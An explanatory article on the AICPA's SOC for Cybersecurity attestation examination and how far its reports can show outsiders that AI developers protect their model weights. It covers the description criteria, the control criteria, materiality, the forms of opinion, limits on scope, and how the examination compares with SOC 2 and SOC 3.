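# SOC for Cybersecurity as public evidence that AI developers protect their model weights

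## What SOC for Cybersecurity is and why it was created

SOC for Cybersecurity is a voluntary examination of how an organization manages its cybersecurity. An independent accountant reviews management's written description of the organization's cybersecurity program, tests the program's controls, and gives a formal opinion on both. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US professional body for certified public accountants, introduced the examination in April 2017. The resulting general-use report can be given to anyone or posted on the company's website.

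People outside a company cannot inspect its networks, read its access logs or question its security staff. They have to rely on what the company tells them, and the company has an incentive to sound secure. It also has a legitimate reason to be vague, because a detailed public account of which systems hold the valuable data, and which tools guard them, would help an attacker. The Center for Audit Quality, a policy organization affiliated with the AICPA, acknowledged this tension in *The CPA's Role in Addressing Cybersecurity Risk* (2017), which is partly a case for a service that audit firms sell. The paper points to a sample description in the AICPA's guidance that aims to be robust "while not providing a roadmap for bad actors". The examination responds to this problem by letting an accountant see the confidential details and giving outsiders a general description and the accountant's conclusion.

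### Why the theft of model weights matters

The files that hold a trained AI model's weights are among the most valuable things a thief could take from the company that developed it. Weights are the numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well, and a trained model consists mainly of them. A large model has many billions of weights. Training one takes a great deal of computing power, data and skilled labor, but anyone with access to the finished weights and a fast enough connection can copy them.

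Anyone with a stolen copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, outside the developer's monitoring and terms of use. They can also train it further, which may remove its refusals and other safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copy and may not notice the theft, since the original stays where it was.

Several groups outside the company therefore want evidence that the weights are safe. Investors want to know whether a competitor could get the company's main asset for nothing, and governments have to consider theft by foreign intelligence services. Members of the public are also at risk if criminals run a capable model without safeguards. They are in the weakest position to ask questions because, unlike large customers, they can't demand security documents before signing a contract.

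Investors in a public company already receive an independent opinion every year from the auditor of its financial statements, but that audit covers very little of the company's security. Blanco-Best (2022), in *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans*, explained why in testimony on behalf of the AICPA to a federal advisory council on employee benefits. The financial auditor examines the systems closest to the accounting data, whereas intruders usually enter through the network perimeter. Even a known breach may require little response from the auditor if it leaves the accounts unchanged. Her example was a theft of benefit-plan members' personal information in which no plan assets went missing. A theft of model weights could fit the same pattern, because a thief can copy them without changing the company's financial records.

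### How attestation works

SOC for Cybersecurity is a form of attestation, in which an independent accountant gives a formal opinion on whether something another party is responsible for meets stated criteria.

The responsible party is normally the company's management, which prepares the description of the cybersecurity program and makes an assertion, a formal statement that the description is properly presented and that the controls were effective. The accountant then gathers evidence and gives an opinion on the same two matters.

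The accountant must be a licensed CPA firm, independent of the company under rules similar to those for financial audits. The company still usually pays for its own examination, because the client is usually its management, according to the Center for Audit Quality. In a few cases the client is an outsider, such as a company considering buying the one being examined.

Without criteria, nobody could examine a claim such as "our security is strong", because two careful examiners could disagree about what it means. SOC for Cybersecurity uses two sets of criteria. The description criteria list what management's description must cover, and the control criteria are the benchmark for judging whether the controls work. The AICPA publishes a set of each. Its control criteria are the trust services criteria, but AICPA's *Overview of Cybersecurity Risk Management Reporting Framework* (2017) lets management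 choose another suitable benchmark, such as the cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the international standard ISO 27001.

SOC for Cybersecurity is an examination, the most demanding type of attestation that accountants offer. In a review, they do less work and reach a more guarded conclusion. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, they carry out a list of checks and report the findings without giving an opinion. An examination aims for reasonable assurance, which the Center for Audit Quality (2022) described in a letter to the US audit regulator as "a high but not absolute level of assurance". The assurance cannot be absolute because accountants test samples, rely on judgment, and can miss what someone has deliberately hidden.

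A clean opinion means the accountant has concluded that, in all material respects, the description meets the description criteria and the controls were effective to achieve the company's cybersecurity objectives, judged by the control criteria. "Material" means, roughly, important enough to affect the judgment of the report's intended readers. A company can therefore receive a clean opinion despite small errors and isolated lapses.

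Under this wording, a clean opinion does not guarantee that nobody has broken in or will do so. The AICPA warned that a company with a highly mature program could still suffer a serious breach and fail to detect it promptly. The opinion also depends on the objectives, which management writes. An AI developer whose objectives covered customer data and service outages could receive a clean opinion that gave readers very little information about how well it protects its weights.

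The Center for Audit Quality defended giving this work to accountants by noting that audit firms have run specialist computer-audit practices since the early 1970s and employ people with security qualifications as well as CPAs. It added that four of the 13 leading security consultancies in a 2016 ranking were CPA firms. Mark Burnette of the firm LBMC was more cautious about the profession as a whole, saying in the Journal of Accountancy's *Cybersecurity* (2017) that many smaller firms lacked the expertise to draw effective conclusions. Neither point settles whether an audit team could judge defenses against a well-funded intelligence service, which is the hardest case for model weights.

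### The SOC family

The initials SOC originally stood for "service organization controls". A service organization is a company that does work for other companies, such as running their payroll or hosting their data. The AICPA later changed the name to System and Organization Controls, and the family now covers other organizations as well. Three of its reports concern service organizations:

- SOC 1 covers controls at a service organization that could affect its customers' financial statements. Blanco-Best warned benefit-plan managers against treating a spotless SOC 1 report as a sign of low cybersecurity risk.
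- SOC 2 covers the controls over the systems that a company uses to serve its customers. Security is the usual core, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. It is a restricted-use report, meant for customers, business partners and others who know the system.
- SOC 3 deals with the same kind of subject as SOC 2 in a short report for general use, without the detailed description, tests and results.

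SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports each come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed as of a particular date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and describes the accountant's tests and their results. For example, a developer might have a rule that two senior engineers must approve any copying of model weights. For a Type 1 report, the accountant would assess whether the rule, as it stood on June 30, was capable of preventing unauthorized copying. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would also check a sample of the copies made between January and June to see whether two engineers had approved each one. The Type 2 report is much stronger evidence, because many well-designed rules aren't followed when people are busy.

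SOC for Cybersecurity doesn't use the labels Type 1 and Type 2, but the same distinction exists. AICPA's *Illustrative Accountant's Report in the Cybersecurity Risk Management Examination* covers a program "throughout the period" between two dates, as a Type 2 report does. A company that is not ready for that can ask for a design-only examination, in which the accountant does not test whether the controls operated. Unlike the other three, SOC for Cybersecurity usually covers the cybersecurity program of a whole organization, whether or not that organization provides services to anyone.

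### From the 2016 drafts to the 2017 framework

The AICPA issued its first auditing standard on the effects of computers in 1974. The accounting profession introduced criteria for electronic commerce in 1997 and for the reliability of systems in 1999, then merged them in 2003 into the forerunner of today's trust services criteria. The SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports followed in 2011. None of these provided for an opinion on a company's security as a whole.

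On September 19, 2016, the AICPA published two exposure drafts (proposed texts open to public comment). One contained the new description criteria, and the other revised the trust services criteria to serve both SOC 2 and the new "cybersecurity examination". Chris Halterman of Ernst & Young, who chaired the AICPA's working group, complained that the many competing security frameworks and readers' differing preferences had produced "a chaotic environment". A company might organize its security around the NIST framework, then find that one customer wanted ISO 27001 and another sent its own questionnaire.

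Comments closed on December 5, and the AICPA (2017) released the final version of both sets of criteria on April 26, 2017. The attestation guide, which has instructions for accountants on carrying out the examination and writing the report, followed in May.

The AICPA said it aimed to create a common language for cybersecurity reporting, "almost akin" to the accounting rules that govern financial statements, but this comparison overstates the similarity. Public companies in the United States have to follow one set of accounting rules, so investors can compare their profits. SOC for Cybersecurity is voluntary, and two companies can both receive clean opinions based on different control criteria and objectives. The common language is mostly in the description criteria.

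In *New AICPA Cybersecurity Risk Management Reporting Framework Explained* (2017), an article from the New Jersey Society of CPAs (NJCPA), Susan Coffey, then the AICPA's executive vice president for public practice, listed the report's readers as board members, analysts, investors, business partners, regulators "and other users". Directors oversee management, so they need to know whether it is handling the risk. Investors and analysts want to know whether a breach could damage the company's value. A business partner may want to know whether it needs a second supplier. Partners whose computers connect to the company's may need to know exactly which access controls protect the connection, but the attestation guide, AICPA's *Reporting on an Entity's Cybersecurity Risk Management Program and Controls*, expressly does not address that need.

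Coffey's list does not include the general public, except perhaps among the "other users". According to the AICPA, the requests that prompted the framework came from corporate directors and senior management, who can commission a private report whenever they like. The general-use designation concerns who may read the report, and companies don't have to publish it. The Center for Audit Quality expected each company to decide with its auditors whether publication was appropriate.

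The AICPA had planned a larger structure, with reports at three levels. Schneider Downs' *AICPA releases SOC for Cybersecurity Examination Guidelines*, a note by an accounting firm, set out the purpose of each:

- The entity level would give readers a view of the key elements of an organization's whole program.
- The service-provider level would add enough detail for customers to manage the risks of relying on a vendor.
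- The supply-chain level would do the same for companies worried about the makers and distributors of the goods they buy.

The entity level came first and is the one called SOC for Cybersecurity. In May 2017, the Center for Audit Quality expected new SOC 2 guidance late that year and supply-chain guidance in 2018. The supply-chain guidance was late, and the AICPA's web page on the SOC family, *System and Organization Controls*, still listed it as under development in 2019.

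In October 2017, the accounting firms BDO, Crowe Horwath and LBMC told the Journal of Accountancy that they planned to offer the examination and expected companies to adopt it widely in time. Burnette predicted that adoption would spread as companies with an opinion led their business partners to get one. But Rod Smith of Crowe Horwath said his firm was still working out what the new opinion would mean for its liability insurance. Surveys and company filings since then suggest that companies have not widely adopted the examination.

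### Whether the framework is still in force

The AICPA has not withdrawn SOC for Cybersecurity. The description criteria are still free to download, and the AICPA still sells the guide, *Reporting on an Entity's Cybersecurity Risk Management Program and Controls*, now in its 2024 edition. The professional body CPA Canada has adapted the guide to Canadian standards.

The 2024 edition of the guide makes modest changes. It incorporates the 2022 revision of the "points of focus", the explanatory notes attached to each of the trust services criteria. It also reflects two amendments to the attestation standards. SSAE 20 changed the description of materiality, and SSAE 21 created a separate service, the direct examination, for cases in which the responsible party makes no assertion. SOC for Cybersecurity did not adopt that model and still has the same three parts as in 2017: management's description,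 management's assertion and the accountant's opinion.

In February 2026 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed rewriting the standards that apply to every examination of this kind. If the board adopts the changes, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

A proposal from October 2026 to reorganize the trust services criteria is more directly relevant to AI developers. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reported that the draft adds points of focus on topics including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of training data. Comments are open until January 15, 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027. Umesh described the proposal only as a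 change to SOC 2, but it would probably also affect SOC for Cybersecurity, since the guide uses the same criteria as its benchmark for controls. Umesh did not list the theft of model weights among the AI topics, so an accountant would presumably still have to examine it under the general criteria on access and confidentiality.

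## What the standards require of the company and the auditor

The AICPA's attestation standards set the general rules for a SOC for Cybersecurity examination. AT-C section 105 includes the conditions for accepting any attestation work, and AT-C section 205 covers how to carry out an examination. The attestation guide explains how to apply both to a cybersecurity program.

### The order of the work

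A company new to the process may begin with a readiness assessment. Blanco-Best described this as a consulting job in which an accountant helps management find the processes and controls that need strengthening. Accountants can also help management draft the description, but neither service produces an opinion.

The examination itself then runs roughly as follows:

1. The auditor decides whether to take the job. Under the AICPA's guide, the audit team must meet the profession's ethical and competence requirements, and the auditor and management must agree on who is responsible for what.
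2. Management, having set the cybersecurity objectives and chosen the control criteria, gives the auditor its description and its written assertion.
3. The auditor works out where the description or the controls are most likely to be materially wrong, and plans the testing around those risks.
4. The auditor checks the description against the evidence and tests the controls.
5. Management confirms in writing the information it gave the auditor, and changes its assertion if the testing has shown it to be wrong.
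6. The auditor forms the two opinions and issues the report.

When accepting and planning the work, the auditor also considers whether management has a reasonable basis for its assertion, according to the guide's index, the AICPA's *Subject Index*. Management therefore needs its own evidence that the controls work, such as internal test results, and can't leave it to the auditor to find out. If management refuses to sign an assertion, the attestation standards require the auditor to withdraw where the law allows.

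### The nineteen description criteria

The description criteria fix the topics that management must cover. The AICPA (2022) quoted seventeen of them in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which was then proposing disclosure rules of its own. The other two are DC1, which appears in the AICPA's *Description Criteria for Use in the Cybersecurity Risk Management Examination*, and DC18, whose substance appears in a summary, the AICPA's *Cybersecurity risk management reporting framework*. In plain words, the nineteen criteria are:

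| Group | Criterion | What management must describe |
|---|---|---|
| Business and operations | DC1 | The company's main products or services and how it distributes them |
| Information at risk | DC2 | The main types of sensitive information it creates, collects, transmits, uses or stores |
| Cybersecurity objectives | DC3 | Its main objectives for availability, confidentiality, integrity of data and integrity of processing |
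| | DC4 | How it sets, maintains and approves those objectives |
| Inherent risk | DC5 | The technologies, people, outside providers and recent changes that significantly affect its risk |
| | DC6 | Serious incidents identified in the past 12 months |
| Governance | DC7 | How it sets and communicates standards of integrity and ethics |
| | DC8 | How the board oversees the program |
| | DC9 | Who is accountable for cybersecurity and who reports to whom |
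| | DC10 | How it hires and develops competent staff and contractors and holds them to their duties |
| Risk assessment | DC11 | How it identifies and assesses risks, including those that come from change |
| | DC12 | How it manages risks from vendors and business partners |
| Communication | DC13 | How it tells its own people what they need to know, including when a security event counts as an incident that needs a response |
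| | DC14 | How it communicates with outsiders about matters affecting the program |
| Monitoring | DC15 | How it checks whether its key controls are working |
| | DC16 | How it reports threats, vulnerabilities and faulty controls to the people who must fix them |
| Control processes | DC17 | How it decides on a response to the risks it has assessed, including the design of controls |
| | DC18 | Its IT infrastructure and the layout of its network |
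| | DC19 | Its key security policies and processes |

Eleven of the nineteen criteria begin with the words "the process". Under these, management explains how the company does something, and a reader may learn little about the results. For example, a company can meet the wording of DC11 by explaining that a team reviews threats every quarter, scores each one for likelihood and damage, and repeats the exercise after a merger or a change of technology. The wording doesn't require the company to publish the scores or name the highest-scoring risks.

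The risks in DC11 are risks that the company won't achieve its cybersecurity objectives. DC3 covers these objectives under four headings. Availability means systems and data are there when people need them, and confidentiality means only authorized people can see the information. Integrity of data means nobody has wrongly altered it, and integrity of processing means systems do their work completely and accurately. For example, a retailer might aim to restore online ordering within four hours of a failure and to keep card details from anyone without a business need to see them. Management needs to disclose only the principal objectives.

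DC4 also requires the company to describe how it sets and approves the objectives. Readers can then learn whether the board approved the objectives or left them to the security department.

Readers can check the objectives against what management writes under DC1 and DC2. The guidance on DC1 suggests that a company with several businesses consider disclosing their relative importance and how management measured it, such as by revenue or assets. DC2 covers the company's sensitive information, which management can describe by type, such as "patient records" or "unreleased product designs", without saying where the files are. If an AI developer did not mention its model weights under DC2, a reader would have good reason to doubt that the rest of the description dealt with them.

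DC5 concerns inherent risk, the risk a company faces before accounting for its controls. The relevant facts include the types of connection the company uses, its service providers, the characteristics of its organization and users, and changes inside and around the company during the period. For example, if two companies require a password and a physical security key at every login, but one has 200 employees in a single building and the other has 20,000 people working from home through a dozen cloud providers, the same control leaves them with very different risks.

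DC8 covers only "the process for board oversight" of the program. A company might write that the head of security reports to a committee of directors four times a year. This would show that the directors had the chance to ask questions, but not that they understood the answers. The AICPA told the SEC that directors need not be cybersecurity specialists if they know enough about the company's risks to oversee them, and that some boards could rely on expert executives or hire independent advisers.

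DC19 comes closest to what most people mean by security. Management must describe its key policies and processes, including those for:

- preventing security events, both deliberate and accidental
- detecting events, identifying which are incidents, responding to them and recovering
- managing processing capacity so that operations can continue during disruptions
- dealing with environmental events, such as floods, and using backups to keep systems available
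- identifying confidential information, deciding how long to keep it, and destroying it at the end of that time

Much of what DC19 covers has little to do with theft, which falls mainly under prevention and detection. A company could write several informative pages about backups and spare capacity but only a paragraph about who can copy its most valuable files.

Management can also keep that paragraph general because, according to the AICPA's letter, the guide warns against disclosures that would help an attacker. A company can say that it restricts and logs access to its most sensitive files without naming the software or the people with access.

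### Which incidents DC6 covers

DC6 is the only criterion that requires a company to report particular security failures. It applies to incidents that the company identified during the 12 months before the end of the period that the description covers, and that "resulted in a significant impairment of the entity's achievement of its cybersecurity objectives". Management must disclose each incident's nature, timing, extent or effect, and disposition, meaning how the company dealt with it.

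Whether an incident falls within the 12-month window depends on when the company identified it, not when the break-in happened. If intruders entered three years ago and the company found them last spring, the incident qualifies. An incident identified 14 months before the end of the period doesn't qualify, even if the company is still repairing the damage. Annual reports leave no gap between windows, but a company that gets a report every other year leaves a full year uncovered.

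The condition about significant impairment excludes more. Management can leave out:

- attacks that the controls stopped, including those that came close to succeeding
- incidents that did some harm to an objective, but not significant harm
- incidents affecting something that no objective covers, however valuable it is

Incidents the company has not identified are missing too. This matters most for theft by copying, which can easily go unnoticed.

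A series of small incidents is harder to classify. The AICPA told the SEC in a letter that companies needed more guidance on how to add up individually immaterial incidents under the SEC's proposed rules, taking account of how they were related and how long they went on. The same difficulty arises under DC6, where five leaks of design files might each look insignificant but together give a competitor the product's full design.

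Some threshold makes sense because large companies face attempted intrusions constantly. A full list would make the few that mattered hard to find and might show attackers which methods had nearly worked. The auditor can disagree with management about which incidents cross the threshold. If the auditor finds an incident that meets both conditions but is missing from the description, the description does not meet the criteria, and the auditor must consider whether the omission is material.

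If a report mentions no incidents, a reader can conclude that management knew of none in those 12 months that it considered serious enough to disclose, and that the auditor found no material omission. The company may still have had breaches.

### The control criteria

A company can satisfy every description criterion by accurately describing a poor program, so the auditor needs a separate benchmark for judging the controls. The usual one is the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, and Confidentiality*, an appendix to the guide. The appendix omits SOC 2's other two categories, processing integrity and privacy.

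Blanco-Best gave the definitions of all three categories. Security means protecting information and systems against unauthorized access, unauthorized disclosure and damage that could affect the company's ability to meet its objectives. Availability means that information and systems are available for operation and use "to meet the entity's objectives". Confidentiality means protecting information the company has designated as confidential, to meet its objectives.

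Many of these criteria come from the internal control framework of COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which US public companies commonly use to evaluate their controls over financial reporting. This is why the first criterion concerns a commitment to integrity and ethical values rather than a technical control. The AICPA added criteria on matters such as access to systems and buildings, day-to-day system operations and changes to software. Each criterion comes with points of focus.

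The AICPA called the trust services criteria "outcome-based" and said that, unlike many other frameworks, they do not require a specific array of controls. A company is expected to identify the requirements it operates under and the cybersecurity objectives that result from them. It then identifies the threats to those objectives and its own vulnerabilities, assesses the likelihood and size of the risks, and operates controls that reduce them to an acceptable level. For example, one company could meet the criteria by keeping its product designs on computers with no internet connection, and another by keeping its designs online and requiring two people to approve each download.

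Because of this flexibility, the criteria don't become obsolete when attackers change their methods, and a small company doesn't have to buy the same tools as a bank. But a reader who sees that a company met the trust services criteria still doesn't know which protections it has in place. For that, the reader has to rely on the description, which is general by design.

The AICPA considered the NIST framework and ISO 27001 when it wrote its own criteria, and management may still choose either instead. Whatever management picks, the criteria must be suitable, which the attestation standards define by four attributes:

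- Relevance means that the criteria bear on the subject. Rules for storing paper records would tell an auditor little about network security.
- Objectivity means freedom from bias. A checklist from a software vendor that rewarded companies for buying its products would fail.
- Measurability means that people applying the criteria get reasonably consistent results. "World-class security" is not measurable.
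- Completeness means that the criteria don't omit factors likely to affect readers' decisions. A standard dealing only with passwords would be incomplete.

The criteria should also be available to readers, who otherwise couldn't tell what the auditor had measured. The AICPA's own criteria count as suitable by definition, because they come from a committee that its governing council designated to set them. The auditor has to judge whether any other criteria are suitable.

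The description criteria must also be suitable, and there may be some choice of these too. The AICPA's sample accountant's report has a blank for the name of the description criteria and gives the AICPA's set as an example. Anyone comparing two companies should therefore check the description criteria as well as the control criteria.

### How the auditor tests the description and the controls

The auditor first needs to know whether the description is true. The AICPA guide's chapter on testing, *Responding to Assessed Risks and Obtaining Evidence*, includes a section on descriptions that contain misstatements or are otherwise misleading. The AICPA's equivalent rules for SOC 2, which it attached to its letter, give an idea of the standard. A SOC 2 description fails if it implies that the company has equipment it doesn't have or follows procedures that nobody performs. It also fails if it contains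 claims that no one can evaluate objectively, such as "advertising puffery".

The auditor also tests the design of the controls and how they operated during the period. Suppose a company has a rule that it will close a departing employee's accounts within 24 hours. The auditor might find a flaw in the design if the personnel department sends its list of leavers to the IT department only once a week, since the IT staff couldn't meet the deadline. If the design is sound, the auditor could pick 40 people who left during the year and check when the company closed each account. Two accounts that stayed open for a week would be exceptions. The auditor would then want to know why they stayed open, whether anyone had used them, and whether another control would have caught the delay.

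The guide's headings show several complications for the auditor. Information from the company may be unreliable, so in this example the auditor would need to know that the list of leavers was complete before sampling from it. Controls can change partway through the year, and the auditor may then need to test both the old and new versions. Some controls never have to operate. For example, a company that suffered no major attack has not had to use its full recovery plan, so the auditor has much less evidence that the plan would work.

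The guide also covers the use of specialists. An audit team could bring in someone with experience breaking into networks to help judge whether the defenses would stop a skilled attacker. The attestation standards require specialists when necessary, but the auditor decides when that is.

### When a problem is material

According to the AICPA's guide, the attestation standards define a misstatement as a difference between how the responsible party evaluates something and how it should be evaluated under the criteria. For example, management makes a misstatement if it writes that it tests its backups monthly but tests them only twice a year. Omissions also count as misstatements.

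A misstatement affects the opinion only if it is material, alone or together with others. Under SSAE 20, an amendment that the 2024 guide incorporates, a misstatement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would influence the judgment of intended users. The older wording, which still appears in the 2018 SOC 2 criteria, covered any misstatement that "could reasonably be expected to influence" their decisions.

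The SOC 2 criteria treat materiality as mainly qualitative. A description is mostly prose, so there is no percentage threshold to apply. The considerations include whether the level of detail is meaningful to readers and whether the wording distorts the facts. As an example of a material omission, the criteria describe a company that leaves out one of its main commitments, compliance with the European Union's data protection law.

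Materiality for the controls is a separate judgment, which the guide ties to the cybersecurity objectives. The two accounts left open for a week might be immaterial if they gave access only to the staff newsletter, but material if one of them gave access to the company's most sensitive designs and the company aimed to keep those secret.

### The two opinions and how they can go wrong

The AICPA's *Forming the Opinion and Preparing the Practitioner's Report*, another chapter of the guide, requires separate opinions on the description and the controls because the two subjects are "distinct but complementary". A company that described its program accurately but failed to operate an important control for half the year might receive a clean opinion on the description and a modified one on the controls. A well-protected company could receive the reverse if its description falsely claimed that its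 security team worked through the night.

AT-C section 205 has three kinds of modified opinion, and the choice depends on what went wrong and how far it spread:

- The auditor gives a qualified opinion when there is a material problem but it is not pervasive. The opinion says, in effect, that everything is in order except for the matter the auditor describes.
- The auditor gives an adverse opinion when the problem is both material and pervasive. This means that the description does not meet the criteria, or that the controls were not effective.
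- The auditor disclaims an opinion when there is too little evidence to form one and the possible effects are both material and pervasive. If the effects could be material but not pervasive, a qualified opinion is enough.

Whether a problem is pervasive is a matter of judgment. Poor records of visitors to one office would probably justify a qualified opinion at most. If the company could not reliably tell who had administrator access to its systems, many other controls would be in doubt, and an adverse opinion would be more likely.

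A company can disclose an incident under DC6 and still receive a clean opinion on its controls. Effective controls give only reasonable assurance that the company will achieve its objectives, and a determined attacker can sometimes get past them. But an incident that significantly impaired an objective is strong evidence that something may have failed, and the auditor would need a convincing explanation before giving a clean opinion.

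### What a design-only report covers

In a design-only examination, the auditor still gives two opinions, but the opinion on controls is narrower. The AICPA's *Illustrative Accountant's Report in a Cybersecurity Risk Management Examination*, the model for the auditor's report, covers the description and "the suitability of the design of controls" as of a single date.

A design-only report may be useful to a company that has just rebuilt its program and has no record of operation to test. It looks much like a full report, but its opening paragraph refers to the suitability of the controls' design on a single date rather than their "effectiveness" over a period.

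### What a reader receives

The guide contains a specimen, the AICPA's *Illustrative Cybersecurity Risk Management Report*, about a fictional company called XYZ Manufacturing. Its title states that it concerns the company's description of its program and the effectiveness of the controls "throughout the period January 1, 20X1, to December 31, 20X1". The report has three sections:

1. The assertion of XYZ's management, which begins by stating that management prepared the attached description
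2. The independent accountant's report
3. XYZ's description of its cybersecurity risk management program

The accountant's report is the part to read first. The AICPA's model wording first identifies the description and the period, then names the description criteria and the control criteria and defines a cybersecurity program. Under AT-C section 205, the report must also set out the responsibilities of management and the auditor, mention any significant inherent limitations, and state the opinion. Any qualification appears in this report, with the reasons for it.

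The Center for Audit Quality (2019) said that management's description is meant to give readers the context they need to understand the conclusions of management and the auditor. Readers of XYZ's report would find the company's objectives, the types of information it regards as sensitive and any incident that met the DC6 threshold in the description.

None of the three sections lists the auditor's tests and their results. Someone who read a clean opinion in XYZ's report would not know how many controls the auditor tested, how large the samples were, or how many exceptions the auditor found and judged immaterial.

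### Whether management can set itself an easy test

The most serious objection to the examination is that management writes the objectives against which the auditor judges the company. For example, a medical device maker whose main asset is its unpatented designs could adopt just two objectives, to keep its website running and to protect employees' personal data. It could meet both even if a competitor stole the designs.

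The choice of objectives affects the company's risk assessment and incident disclosures as well as the final opinion. Under DC11 the company assesses risks to its objectives, so the assessment might omit theft of the designs. Under DC6 it reports incidents that significantly impaired its objectives, so it might not have to disclose the theft. The trust services criteria don't provide an independent minimum, because their definitions of security, availability and confidentiality all refer to the company's objectives. Management also decides what confidentiality covers, because it applies only to information the company has designated as confidential.

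There are reasonable arguments for letting management propose the objectives, but they don't show that an auditor should accept whatever management proposes. Management knows the business better than the AICPA does. Companies also have different things to lose, so a single list for a hospital, a bank and a games studio would be too weak for some and needlessly expensive for others.

The auditor has to consider whether the objectives are suitable. The AICPA's guide covers this in its chapter on accepting and planning the work, where the index lists seven paragraphs on it, and again under a separate heading in its chapter on evidence. Members of the public are unlikely to know how demanding this test is, because the guide costs nonmembers $119.

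Under the general rules, an auditor who thinks the objectives are too weak can ask management to revise them before accepting the work, and can decline the job if management refuses. After accepting it, the auditor still has some grounds to challenge weak objectives under the description criteria. DC3 covers the company's principal objectives, and a device maker that describes its designs as sensitive under DC2 would struggle to explain why those objectives don't include protecting them. If management won't correct a material omission, the auditor must issue a qualified or adverse opinion on the description. An auditor who concludes that the whole report would mislead readers can also withdraw where the law allows.

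Vague objectives are open to challenge too. Under one of the COSO principles in the trust services criteria, a company should specify its objectives clearly enough to identify and assess the risks to them. "We protect information appropriately" would not meet that standard, because no one could say what would count as a failure.

These safeguards should work fairly well when an objective is missing or vague, but they are much less effective when it is clear and modest. Suppose the device maker revises its objectives and now aims to keep its designs from "unauthorized employees and common criminals". This objective is specific, it concerns the right asset, and an auditor can test controls against it, but it leaves out foreign intelligence services, which may be the most capable thieves the company faces. The trust services criteria do not specify how strong an attacker a company must resist,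 so an auditor who wanted a higher standard would have to argue for it from the company's own circumstances, against the client paying for the examination.

Readers have some protection because the description includes the objectives. A knowledgeable reader of a published report can see that the objectives mention only common criminals. The weakness is harder to spot if the company writes only that it protects its designs "from unauthorized access". The company may have had ordinary thieves in mind, and the auditor may have tested the controls on that basis, while the reader assumes that the objective covers every kind of attacker.

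## How its scope and publication differ from SOC 2 and SOC 3

Management writes the objectives, decides how much of the company the auditor examines, and chooses whether to commission SOC for Cybersecurity, SOC 2, SOC 3 or a combination. The three are easy to confuse because accountants carry them all out under the same attestation standards and often with the same control criteria. The AICPA released a paper to clarify how SOC for Cybersecurity differs from SOC 2, according to FEI Daily's *Cybersecurity Examinations Paper*, a notice for financial executives.

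SOC 2 and SOC for Cybersecurity serve different readers. AICPA's *Illustrative Comparison of the Cybersecurity Risk Management Examination*, an appendix to the attestation guide, describes the purpose of SOC 2 as helping customers evaluate their own internal controls. For example, a hospital that sends its billing to an outside firm remains responsible for its patients' records, so it needs to know which controls the firm operates and which it must operate itself. SOC for Cybersecurity is for readers such as investors in the billing firm, who have a broader interest in its security.

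The table below draws mainly on AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, which the US Department of Labor received in 2022. The SOC 2 column describes a Type 2 report, and the last column describes a full examination, not a design-only one.

| | SOC 2 (Type 2) | SOC 3 | SOC for Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have one | A service organization, or part of one | A service organization, or part of one | Any organization |
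| What it usually covers | The systems that provide a service | The systems that provide a service | The whole organization's cybersecurity program |
| What the controls must achieve | Commitments to customers and system requirements | Commitments to customers and system requirements | Cybersecurity objectives |
| Control criteria | Trust services criteria, in the categories management selects | Trust services criteria, in the categories management selects | Trust services criteria for security, availability and confidentiality, or another suitable set |
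| Suppliers' controls | Management may leave them out | Management may leave them out | Management is responsible for all controls in the program |
| Who may read it | Named kinds of reader who know the system | Anyone | Anyone, unless the auditor restricts it |
| Auditor's tests and results | Included | Not included | Not included |

### How much of the company the auditor examines

According to *SOC2* (2025), a paper by the audit firm KPMG, management chooses several things before a SOC 2 examination, including the services and system to cover, the trust services categories, the type of report, the period, and whether to include other companies that help provide the service. The system consists of the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data behind a service.

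Suppose a drug company also sells hospitals an online service for tracking prescriptions. Its SOC 2 report would normally cover the servers, software and staff behind that service. The research network, where the company keeps its unpublished formulas, could fall outside the report's scope. The company could receive a clean SOC 2 opinion even if every employee could copy the formulas.

A SOC for Cybersecurity examination covers the whole entity by default, so it would normally include both the prescription service and the research network. But the AICPA allows management to narrow the examination to a particular system, business unit or function, and the Center for Audit Quality added that it can be limited to one or more types of information. SOC 2 can also cover a whole organization, as well as a business unit or a single system, according to the audit firm risk3sixty's *Overview of the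 SOC for Cybersecurity*.

A narrow scope can make the report more or less useful, depending on what it covers. Readers would learn nothing about the drug company's formulas from an examination limited to its prescription service. But if the company limited the examination to the formulas, the auditor would concentrate on the people and systems with access to them, and readers might learn more than they would from an entity-wide report with one paragraph on the formulas. An AI developer could similarly commission an examination of only the controls over its model weights.

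Readers need to know whether the examination covered a company's whole program or only part of it. AT-C section 205 requires the auditor's report to identify its subject matter, and the AICPA's model wording does this in the opening paragraph. An auditor who examined only the prescription service must therefore identify that service as the subject, not the whole program. The AICPA's guide also has separate guidance on evaluating a description when the examination covers only part of a program. A description that implied wider coverage would be misleading, and the auditor would have to ask management to correct it.

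A report that identifies the part of a company the auditor examined may not list the parts left out. If the opening paragraph names "the prescription service," readers will notice that the research laboratories are missing only if they already know the company has them. The SOC 2 rules go a little further, because the description criteria that the AICPA (2022) attached to its letter to the SEC require management to clarify which functions the examination includes if readers might otherwise be confused. For either kind of report, readers can check for omissions by comparing the title and opening paragraph with an independent list of the company's businesses, such as the one in its annual report.

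### How the same criteria can set different tests

SOC 2 and SOC 3 always use the trust services criteria, but management selects the categories. If a company chooses only security, the auditor applies the common criteria, which include controls on access, but not the additional criteria for confidentiality. When an auditor uses the trust services criteria in SOC for Cybersecurity, they cover security, availability and confidentiality.

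The same criterion can lead to different tests in SOC 2 and SOC for Cybersecurity, because many criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives" and the objectives differ. The AICPA illustrated this with criterion CC6.4, which concerns physical access to places such as data centers and stores of backup tapes. In SOC 2, the company must restrict access well enough to meet its commitments to customers and its system requirements, whereas in SOC for Cybersecurity it must do so well enough to meet its cybersecurity objectives.

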